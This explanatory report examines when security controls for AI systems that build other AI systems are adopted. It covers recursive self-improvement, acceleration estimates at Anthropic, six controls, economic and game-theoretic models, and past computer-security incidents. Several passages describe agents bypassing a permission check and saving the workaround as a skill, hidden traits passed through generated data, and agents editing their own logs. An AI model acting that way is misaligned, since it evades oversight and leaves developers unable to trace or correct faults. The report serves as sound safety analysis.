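# Before or after the incident: when AI systems that build other AI systems get security controls

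## Which AI systems and which controls are in question

AI that builds AI refers to AI systems that create, train or alter other AI systems or their own successors, with or without human direction. By 2026, leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), relied on such systems in most of their research. A security control is a technical or organisational measure that limits what such a system can reach, what it can change or what people can use it for.

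Developers adopt some controls because someone argued in advance that a harm was possible, and others only after the harm has occurred. Which order is more common for AI that builds AI depends a good deal on how one defines such a system, a control, and "before".

### From coding help to full recursive self-improvement

In the mildest case, a programmer asks a model for a piece of training software, reads the result and decides whether to keep it. The model has built part of an AI system, but a person made every important decision. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, can by contrast take a research question, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments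 and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

Other systems act on AI agents directly. They generate the data that trains another model, grade its answers, or rewrite its tools and instructions. One coding agent revised its own orchestration code (the program that decides which steps the agent takes), and its developers reported better benchmark scores afterwards.

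Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system helps build a more capable one, which then does the same. It is "full" when no human takes part. Writers disagree about what the term covers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses it whenever an AI system helps to improve whatever determines its later capabilities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The loop is already running inside several companies under the wider definition but has not started under the narrower one.

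Gong and colleagues place a system between these ends by asking how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention. An agent that corrects its answer within one task and keeps nothing has made a local improvement. If it stores the correction for later tasks, it has adapted persistently. They call it recursive development once the system alters the procedure that produces or judges later changes.

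Their notation makes the last step precise. A system's state at round t is Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ), where B is the computing base it runs on, A is whatever the agent keeps between tasks (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and θ is the model's parameters. An updater U generates candidate changes from the current state and recent experience. An evaluator J guides the choice of one candidate, Δₜ, and the next state is Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ). In ordinary retraining, θ changes and engineers remain responsible for U and J. Once the system can also rewrite U or J, a mistake in one round can alter what counts as a good change in every later round.

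The full loop matters for the timing of controls because it might be fast. Chan and colleagues summarise the economics in one quantity, r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady at 1 and slows below it. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Both assumptions are very uncertain. On the limited data available, a loop driven by software alone could not take off if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. Still, a control that takes two years to go from proposal to general use would be of little help in such a period,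 and Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance.

### How far the work had gone by late 2026

Most of the widely repeated figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that the AI share of its merged code (code approved and added to its working software) rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also estimates that the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, relay both figures. They also quote OpenAI on AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company" and Google on AI use in almost all work that involves writing code.

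Neither percentage measures speed. A model can write four out of five lines of a program while a person decides what the program is for. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own models produced the ratings behind the 26% figure.

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times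 as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, which by simple arithmetic would mean a speedup of roughly 1.7 times from AI alone.

The headline estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR counted models from all developers. METR would not have been surprised by a true value near 1.3 or near 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number, about 12 times their unaided productivity, but METR treated the polls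 as very weak evidence. In May, a review by METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In its public August risk report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic considered a true figure above 2 plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model) put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling by then. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave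 1.7, and METR attributed the difference from its own 1.9 to newer models that Anthropic had not released. All of these estimates fall within METR's interval, and they differ mainly in which models were included.

Anthropic sells Claude and listed its shares on the stock exchange in November 2026, so a high figure for automation is good advertising. The company has less reason to welcome a high figure for acceleration, which can bring it closer to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But it depends on AI companies for access and for free use of their models. METR is therefore a more credible source than Anthropic on the size of the speedup, though not a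 fully independent one.

People were still in charge of the work. Anthropic's researchers used the models mostly as assistants, and METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). He was arguing for limits on the practice, which gave him a reason to present it as close, but his statement about the present agrees with what METR found from inside the company.

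### Two differences from ordinary software

A fault in an AI system that builds other AI systems can pass to its successors, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stays in that program until someone fixes it. (Compilers, which translate source code into programs that a machine can run, are a partial exception.) Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first gives one unsafe answer and saves nothing. The second saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score for finishing the task, and uses the skill again in later work. If developers then train a model on records of that work, the model may learn the workaround, and deleting the original skill would no longer remove it.

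Parts of this chain have experimental support. Gong and colleagues cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that did not visibly express it. Other studies they cite found hidden behaviours that survived later safety training. They rightly caution that these experiments do not show faults building up over many rounds of self-improvement. Two successors may also have the same defect because of a shared cause, so an investigator needs records of where each change came from and separate tests of each successor before calling the defect inherited.

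The other difference is that outsiders can see very little of how AI developers use their newest models. Customers run the software a company sells, and security researchers can buy a copy and take it apart. AI developers use their newest models internally first, and Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research with no outside visibility. The mandatory reporting rules they reviewed either cover internal research use inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

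When METR did its assessment, the public had no access to the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. His argument has some force, but it would apply just as well to almost any future disclosure about how AI speeds up AI research.

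Outsiders have some access to internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable ones for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, as part of what METR described as a pilot exercise.

### Six controls

The controls that matter most for AI that builds AI are these.

- An isolated training or test environment is a set of machines with no route, or only a few monitored routes, to the internet and to the company's other systems. It limits how far an agent can get when it does something outside its task.
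- Restricted access to model weights narrows the group of people and programs that can read or copy the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, out of reach of every other control in this list.
- Human review of AI-written changes to training code means that a person reads and approves each change before it takes effect. The control weakens as volume grows, because reviewers who face thousands of changes a day start to approve what they have not understood.
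- A log that the system cannot alter records an agent's actions in a place where the agent has no permission to edit or delete. Without one, an investigator may be relying on an account that the agent under investigation was able to rewrite.
- Evaluation before internal use means that the developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before staff put it to work inside the company. Testing only before public release comes too late here, since the model may by then have spent months helping to build its successor.
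- A waiting period bars the developer from using a new model to improve later ones for a fixed time after training. Anthropic announced one of 14 days in November 2026.

Isolation, weight restrictions, review and logging all have long histories in ordinary computer security, but a waiting period makes sense only for a technology that helps produce its own next version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, along with testing and outside evaluators.

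The six controls also act at different points in the loop. Isolation and weight restrictions contain a system whatever its faults. Review and evaluation are meant to stop a fault before the next system inherits it, and a waiting period gives people time to do both properly. A log doesn't prevent anything by itself, but it may be the only way to find out later which successors inherited a fault.

### How to date a control

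Whether a control came early or late depends on two dates, one for the danger and one for the control, and there are several possible dates for each.

This report uses four terms to describe the danger. A warning is a published argument that a harm is possible, made before anyone has shown that it is. A demonstration is a test or research result that shows, without creating victims, that the harm can happen. An incident is an event outside a planned test in which a system or an attacker affects someone who did not consent. Harm at scale is one or more incidents that affect many people or organisations.

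A control has four stages. It is proposed when someone describes it publicly, available once a developer could install it, on by default when users get it without asking, and required when a law, contract or binding company rule makes it mandatory. The adoption lag is the time between a warning, demonstration or incident and the control's general use. In most cases general use means on by default, because an optional safeguard doesn't protect many people if few switch it on.

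The following timeline is invented. The control is a log that AI agents cannot alter.

| Year | The danger | The control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher warns that agents could erase their own records | The same researcher proposes the log |
| 3 | A laboratory test shows an agent doing it | |
| 4 | | A vendor offers the log as an option |
| 5 | An agent damages one customer's data and deletes the trace | |
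| 6 | | Most developers switch the log on by default |
| 9 | The same fault strikes thousands of companies | |
| 10 | | A law requires the log |

For example, developers switched the log on by default in year 6. That was five years after the warning, three years after the demonstration and one year after the first incident, so a critic can call it late on three counts. It was also three years before harm at scale, so a defender of the industry can call it foresight. The judgment also depends on which stage of the control is dated. The log was available a year before anyone suffered harm, while the law came after all four events.

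The fairest single test is probably to compare the date of the first incident with the date the control came into general use, because the incident puts the harm beyond dispute and general use means the control protects most of those at risk. This test is demanding and can hide useful earlier work. In this example, developers could act within a year of the incident only because a vendor had the product ready. The test also doesn't specify whose incident counts. A developer that has had no incident of its own might adopt the log in year 6 after reading about a rival's, in which case it has acted before its own first incident but after the industry's.

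Dates alone don't show whether an incident led to a control. Developers may have planned the change in year 4 and finished it in year 6 regardless of the incident. The record is also biased, because a control that works early enough prevents the incident and leaves no date to measure from. A history that starts from famous incidents will therefore find mostly late controls.

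## Economic models of when to pay for security

A company that adopts a security control only after an incident may have been careless, or it may have waited on purpose. Economists have modelled this decision for ordinary computer security since the early 2000s, and in several of their models waiting is the better option. Those results depend on assumptions that fit the theft of credit-card numbers fairly well but fit AI that builds AI less well. How much less depends on the type of failure.

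### Why waiting can pay

A real option is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. Security spending usually includes one, because a company that doesn't buy a safeguard this month can still buy it next month. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and colleagues work through an example that Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn first published in 2003.

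In the example, a company can hire security consultants for $1 million a year, with no refund. The consultants would prevent breaches, saving the company either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. Hiring them at once saves an expected $1.44 million over twelve months, or $440,000 after the fee. After one month, the company will know the true figure. If it waits until then and hires the consultants only in the high case, it has a one-half chance of saving $200,000 a month for eleven months, or $1.2 million after the fee. Waiting therefore yields an expected $600,000, which is $160,000 more than hiring at once, and this difference is the value of the option to wait.

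Waiting saves money in the low case, in which a company that hired at once would lose $520,000 on consultants it didn't need. In the high case, waiting costs the company $200,000 for a month of breaches. If that first month cost more than $520,000, hiring at once would be better. The example also assumes that after one month of breaches the company will know for certain which case it is in, and that the consultants will still be available at the same fee.

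Gordon and Loeb's later version adds a way for the company to learn without suffering the breaches itself. If it joins a group whose members report their breaches to one another, and can use those reports to predict its own savings with 85% accuracy, acting on the reports is worth $646,000, more than waiting. Hiring early pays whenever the accuracy is above 72%. The case for waiting is therefore weaker when a company can learn from other companies' incidents.

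*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces many threats. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest attack still open, but only if it is profitable. In the repeated version of the game, the defender can close each hole after an attack reveals it, and the attacker moves on to the next weakest link.

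The numerical example has 25 threats, an asset worth $1 million and a loss of $25,000 per attack. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the defender is about the cost of attacks.

| σ | Defences bought with one chance to defend | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start with repeated chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
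| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At σ = 1, the defender who can react later starts with fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but earns a better return on security spending (52.8%, against 31.2% for the defender with only one chance) because less is wasted on threats that never materialise. At σ = 4 and above, the defender with only one chance can't tell which threats matter and gives up on defence. At these levels, being able to react later leads to more protection from the start.

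Something similar happened to British banks. After they required a chip and PIN for card payments in shops, fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. The banks had not foreseen how fast the fraud would shift, and many then began issuing card readers for online payments.

Böhme and Moore show that uncertainty alone can explain why a defender waits, even one who is diligent and bears all the losses. They also find that large upfront costs can increase early protection when uncertainty is moderate, whereas in Gordon and Loeb's model, spending that a company can't recover makes waiting more attractive. The two models therefore don't give a general rule for when to adopt controls that are expensive to set up, such as an isolated training environment.

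*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the strongest formal case for reacting. It models a system as a network of states, such as "the attacker controls the web server", joined by links that represent the steps an attacker can take. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the links, and putting more on a link makes that step more expensive for the attacker. The defender discovers each link only when an attacker uses it. After each attack, an algorithm moves some of the budget towards the links that attackers have used, based on all past attacks rather than only the latest.

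Barth and his co-authors compare the reactive defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but must choose a single allocation and keep it. They measure the return on attack, which is the attacker's total payoff divided by total cost. For any ε above zero, the return against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the return against the best fixed defence, provided the game lasts enough rounds. They assume that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move its budget without penalty, and that it can observe earlier attacks.

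The reactive defender can do better than a proactive defender who has misjudged the attacker. Suppose only one of ten equally defended targets is valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one spreads the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew. The reactive defender learns from the attacks which target is valuable.

"Enough rounds" is an important condition. A related theorem in the same paper limits how much more profit per attack the attacker can make against the reactive defender than against the best fixed one. The limit is B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + m)/T, where B is the defence budget, E the number of links, T the number of attacks, and m an average that equals 1 if all links have an attack surface (a measure of how hard they are to defend) of 1. With ten such links, the limit is about 4% of the budget after 1,000 attacks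 and 14% after 100. After five attacks it is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm may do well much sooner than the limit implies, but the theorem doesn't prove that. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a bank that faces card fraud every day than to an AI developer with a handful of serious incidents.

### A worked example with two periods

A smaller calculation shows what makes waiting worthwhile. Suppose a control costs 10 per period and prevents all losses. The danger is real with probability 0.3, in which case each unprotected period costs L. There are two periods, and later costs count as much as earlier ones.

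A developer can pay 20 for protection now or wait. Waiting carries a 0.3 chance of losing L in the first period, and if that happens, the developer pays 10 for protection in the second. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.3 × (L + 10), which is less than 20 if L is below about 56.7.

This assumes that the developer notices the loss. If half of all incidents go unnoticed and each of those also leaves the second period unprotected, waiting costs 0.3 × (L + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × L), and the break-even point falls to 41.1.

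| L | Act now | Wait, all incidents noticed | Wait, half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 21 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 33 | 46.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 303 | 451.5 |

The example favors early action by assuming that the control stops all loss, which real controls rarely do. If the control prevented only half of the loss, the break-even point with every incident noticed would double to about 113, so a weak control is worth buying early only when the danger is large.

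A reliable test would improve on both strategies. If it showed before the first period whether the danger was real, the developer would buy the control only when it was needed, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. Acting now without the test costs 20, so the test is worth up to 14 by comparison. A demonstration can thus supply the information that a waiting developer would otherwise get from an incident. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) similarly extends Böhme and Moore's model to include secure engineering before release, which reduces the defender's uncertainty about weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive.

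### Losses that nobody recovers from

In the two-period example, waiting saves an expected 17 in spending on the control, whatever the size of L, but the expected loss grows in proportion to L. At L = 1,000, waiting costs 303, about fifteen times as much as acting. If the loss destroys the company, or much more than that, the company has no second period in which to use what it has learned.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting has extra value when an action would cause irreversible loss and better information may come later. For example, if building on a natural area would destroy it for good, a developer who waits can still build in the future.

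This argument also favours patience, but it supports delaying the risky activity, because the loss can't be undone. In Gordon and Loeb's example, the company instead delays the security purchase, because it can't recover the consultants' fee. The two-period example leaves out the option of delaying the activity, since the developer runs the system in both periods whatever it decides about the control. A real developer could postpone using the system until it knows more, but it would give up the benefits in the meantime.

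Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, study events that can happen only once, such as death or bankruptcy, and events so terrible that no one can reasonably plan for more than one. Barth and his co-authors accept that their approach doesn't suit such cases, because there is no "next round" after a catastrophic attack.

A large enough L would seem to justify almost any control, including one that does nothing. With L at 10,000, acting now is cheaper whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.2%. With L at a million, the threshold is about 0.002%, and nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely. So a developer still needs some evidence that the danger is plausible and that the control would reduce it. A larger loss does reduce how much evidence the developer needs, and it makes waiting for an incident a bad way to get that evidence.

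### Costs that fall on other people

The analysis so far assumes that the developer bears the whole loss. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, explained in 2001 why the people who could fix a flaw often don't bear the losses it causes. In the two-period example, suppose the developer bears only a quarter of L and outsiders bear the rest. The developer now prefers to wait unless L exceeds about 227, although early action is better overall once L exceeds 56.7. For losses between those figures, a developer that correctly calculates its own interest will wait when it would be better overall to act early.

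Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives about security spending and found that companies gave little or no thought to losses that fell on others. Böhme and Moore warn that their model covers only the defender's private costs, so a strategy that is sensible for one company may still warrant a public response.

Interdependence can discourage companies from paying for protection even when each cares about its own losses. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives the example of two airlines. Each can pay 185 to screen the bags it checks in. Without screening, it has a 0.2 probability that one of its own bags destroys a plane, at a loss of 1,000. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 0.1 probability that a dangerous bag is transferred from that airline. Neither airline has time to check transferred bags.

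If its rival screens bags, an airline can remove an expected loss of 200 by spending 185 on screening, so it should screen too. If its rival doesn't screen, the benefit falls to 180, which is less than the cost, because a bag transferred from the rival may destroy the plane anyway. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both airlines to screen, and another for neither to screen, meaning that neither airline can gain by changing its decision alone. Each airline pays 185 if both screen, but has an expected loss of 280 if neither does.

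Computer networks can be worse, since one infected machine may give an attacker access to all the others. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, the incentive to protect a machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. AI developers are less tightly connected, but a company that isolates its own agents can still be harmed by a rival's agents, or by an attacker running a model whose weights a rival failed to protect.

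The remedy in this model is coordination, which may not require everyone to agree at the start. Heal and Kunreuther show that one company, or a small group, can sometimes tip all the others into protecting themselves. In some cases the most influential companies also impose the largest risks on others. Browser makers, for example, had considerable influence over whether websites adopted encrypted connections. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, one might be able to tip the rest, provided its rivals would prefer to protect themselves once it had done so.

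### When a rival can start recursive self-improvement

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses a game to show when that condition holds. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts it gains a benefit of 1. Each process also causes an expected damage of r, which both parties suffer equally. The payoffs depend on whether two processes are more dangerous than one.

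| What happens | Your payoff if risks add up | Your payoff if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only you start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only the rival starts | −r | −r |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add up, each party does better by starting whenever r is below 1, whatever its rival does. When r is below 1/2, both are better off if both start than if neither does. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start although both would have preferred that neither did. At Conitzer's middle value of r = 3/4, for example, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. When r is above 1, starting harms even the party that starts, so neither has a reason to do it.

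The risks might not add up if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one lit candle would burn it down. If r is above 1, it is an equilibrium for both parties to hold back. But however large r is, it is also an equilibrium for both to start, because once one has started, the other can't reduce the damage by holding back and may as well take the benefit. Conitzer thinks the parties are most likely to reach this bad equilibrium through habit, like tenants who have always burned tiny candles safely and one day find only very large ones on sale.

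"They will do it anyway" is closer to the flammable house than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which many people use to describe the race between AI developers. In the flammable house, each party wants to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will, so credible inspection may be enough. An agreement in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs enforcement because each party has a reason to break its promise to hold back.

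The game can also help explain spending on controls. Suppose a control costs k and cuts the expected damage from a developer's own process by δ. If the risks are additive, the developer and its rival each gain δ, so the developer pays only if k is below δ, even though the control is worth 2δ to the two of them together. If the risks are not additive, controlling one process achieves little while the rival's process runs without controls. Each developer's reason to pay then depends on whether the other pays, as with the airlines.

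Conitzer acknowledges that his model is simple. It assumes that both parties know and agree on the value of r, while the real dispute is largely about that value. Disagreement can make the result worse. Suppose the risks are not additive, one developer believes r is 1/4, and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist starts regardless. The pessimist then expects −1/2 from starting and −3/2 from holding back, so it starts as well, even though it considers the whole project a mistake.

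### Survivable, noticed and repeated losses

Reactive security works when a defender can survive a loss, notices it, and faces a similar problem again. These conditions hold in only some cases where AI systems build other AI systems.

A developer can recover from many failures. If an agent breaks something in a test environment, the developer can repair the damage. If a successor inherits a fault, the developer can return to an earlier model, as long as it has good records of what changed. If model weights are stolen, the company will probably survive, but it can't get the copies back, and a control it buys afterwards protects only later models. In the two-period example, the break-even point falls to 33.3 if the loss continues into the second period whatever the developer does. The case for early adoption is therefore stronger for restrictions on access to weights than for most other controls.

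Nobody knows whether the losses from full recursive self-improvement would be survivable. Conitzer describes possible outcomes ranging from a stronger version of today's AI to systems whose reasoning people could not follow. He doubts that anyone has worked out which is most likely. A company that plans to learn from its first serious failure is assuming one of the milder outcomes.

The assumption that the defender notices attacks is even weaker. Barth's defender sees the attacker's whole path after every round. An AI developer may see much less, because inherited faults can stay hidden and an agent may be able to edit its own log. Developers discovered some of the 2026 incidents well after they happened.

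A reactive strategy therefore needs some controls in place before the first incident. Every later reaction depends on information from logs that the system can't alter and from evaluation before internal use, so a developer could reasonably put these two controls in place early and postpone some of the others. Barth et al. similarly advise companies to buy monitoring tools and build a security team that can respond quickly.

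Sharing information would also help. Gordon and Loeb say reports are most accurate when the companies are alike, and the leading AI developers do similar work. The executives Gordon and Loeb interviewed saw the value of sharing but wanted protection from legal liability. AI developers also have the commercial reasons for secrecy that Anthropic gave for its redactions.

Repetition is the hardest condition to judge. Developers train one model after another, so in a sense the game has many rounds. But each new AI model can open new attack routes, while the attack network in Barth's model stays the same and the defender only discovers more of it. Matching the best fixed defence is less of an achievement when the system keeps changing. The defender must also be able to move its resources freely. Reassigning staff takes days, but rebuilding the isolation around a large training run can take far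 longer.

Fast AI development could eliminate the later rounds. In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, several generations of models could pass before a new control was in general use. Conitzer adds that if people hand alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) entirely to an AI system, building that system is the last alignment work people do, so they would not get another attempt.

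However, Conitzer also notes that leading models have shown new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure that anyone had clearly anticipated them. A developer can't prepare a specific defence against a failure that nobody has imagined, so some learning from events is unavoidable. Developers need enough time between rounds for that learning. A waiting period provides that time, though Anthropic's 14 days are long enough only for faults that its staff can find and fix within them.

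## Computer security controls that followed incidents

People who work in computer security often say that nobody pays for protection until after a disaster. They usually cite four cases: the first large internet worm in 1988, the worms that hit Windows between 2001 and 2003, the theft of card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013, and the slow spread of encrypted web connections. In all four, most users got the security control only after a harmful event. But three of the controls already existed by then, and the companies involved had already begun to introduce the ones for payment cards and web encryption.

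### The Morris worm and CERT

In December 1973, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973) warned users of the ARPANET, the US military research network that preceded the internet, that many of them chose easily guessed passwords and that people could dial in to the network without identifying themselves. In the preceding weeks, someone had already crashed at least two large machines, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of a third.

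Fifteen years later, on 2 November 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It spread by using flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Spafford, who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that it quickly broke more than half the passwords at some sites.

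It is less clear whether anyone had reported the software flaws. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, several people had told Berkeley, whose version of Unix ran on the affected machines, about one unsafe default setting years earlier. Torek (1990), in *Unix System Security*, denied that the software's maintainers had ever received such a report. Metcalfe, however, had already warned about weak passwords.

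The damage was modest, and nobody measured it well. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from taking an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of the machines at MIT and applying it to the whole network of about 60,000. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a Harvard researcher who thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely and put the total loss between $100,000 and $10 million. The universities and laboratories that owned the machines bore that loss, mostly in staff time. NASA's Ames Research Center put its share at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000. Officials at one software vendor told GAO that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

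Confusion slowed the response. Users didn't know whom to tell, and sites that disconnected for safety also lost access to the fixes. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, coordinated much of the work over 72 hours. Six days later they sent the head of the agency a memo recommending a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) started at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, 12 days after the worm, and DARPA (1988) announced it in December as a prototype for other teams. Several more soon followed, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Response Teams*.

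The response team was set up much faster than any other control in this section. It needed staff and a budget, and DARPA could supply both without persuading thousands of users or a dozen vendors to change anything.

Prevention went much more slowly. More than a month after the worm, several vendors still hadn't supplied patches for the flaws it had used. In November and December, intruders got into machines at Livermore and the Mitre Corporation through another flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a fix in October. The vendor of the affected Livermore machines had not yet passed on a fix, and Mitre's staff had patched many of their computers but missed the one the intruders found. GAO thought the new teams were useful but not enough, and it asked the president's science adviser to set up a group responsible for security across the whole network.

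The worm led to the creation of an organisation for dealing with emergencies within two weeks, but one of the main causes of emergencies was still common 15 years later. By 2003, Spafford could point to hundreds of newer flaws of one type that the worm had used, in which a program accepts more input than it has room for. Programmers had known about the problem all along but kept using the same unsafe routines.

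### Microsoft and a firewall that was switched off

Microsoft learned of the Code Red worm on 13 July 2001, and within two weeks the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees in a memo that security would now take priority over new features. In the memo, printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates mentions the previous year's viruses and the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Microsoft's later account, *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, attributes the memo to a series of cyberattacks that included Code Red and Nimda.

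The worms seem to have strengthened an effort that a few Microsoft employees had already begun. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that in 2001 a small team was already helping developers to secure individual features, though he doesn't give the month in which it started. The developers asked the same questions so often that he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, decided to write a book. The worms then gave them better material for the book and made some customers reconsider Microsoft's web server. In October, staff working on .NET, the company's new software platform, found serious bugs of their own and paused development to look for more. Gates met Howard in December, read the book, and sent the memo a few weeks later.

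Gates also gave a commercial reason, writing that people would not use .NET unless they trusted it. Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack responded in *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) that Microsoft would have to earn that trust, and they proposed ways to judge its progress.

The firewall in Windows XP is a fair test of what the memo achieved. A firewall blocks network traffic that the user hasn't asked for. Windows XP had one when Microsoft released it in October 2001, but it was off unless the user turned it on, for example through a setup wizard. The first large update, Service Pack 1, came out eight months after the memo, and according to Microsoft's documentation the firewall was still off by default.

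In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Within days, Steven Lipner, the company's director of security strategy, announced that Microsoft would start shipping Windows XP with the firewall on. He still thought that leaving it off had probably been right for 2001, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003). Service Pack 2 made the change in August 2004, a year after Blaster and almost three years after the firewall became available. By the end of that month, Manion and McDowell (2004) had issued a US government alert about the update, *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*.

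eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* claims that the old firewall would have protected XP users from Nimda, Blaster and Sasser, a worm of 2004, if they had turned it on. This is least convincing for Nimda, which appeared a month before XP went on sale and also spread by email. It is more plausible for Blaster. But the old firewall also blocked things that people wanted to do, such as sharing, so Microsoft could not simply have flipped the switch in 2001 without annoying many customers. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Network Protection Technologies*, describe the protections in the version that Microsoft shipped three years later. It let users make exceptions for particular programs and let companies manage the settings centrally. Seltzer (2004), in *Dont Toss That Personal Firewall*, makes the better criticism: a firewall built this way and switched on from the start would have prevented much of the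 damage from the worms of 2003 and 2004.

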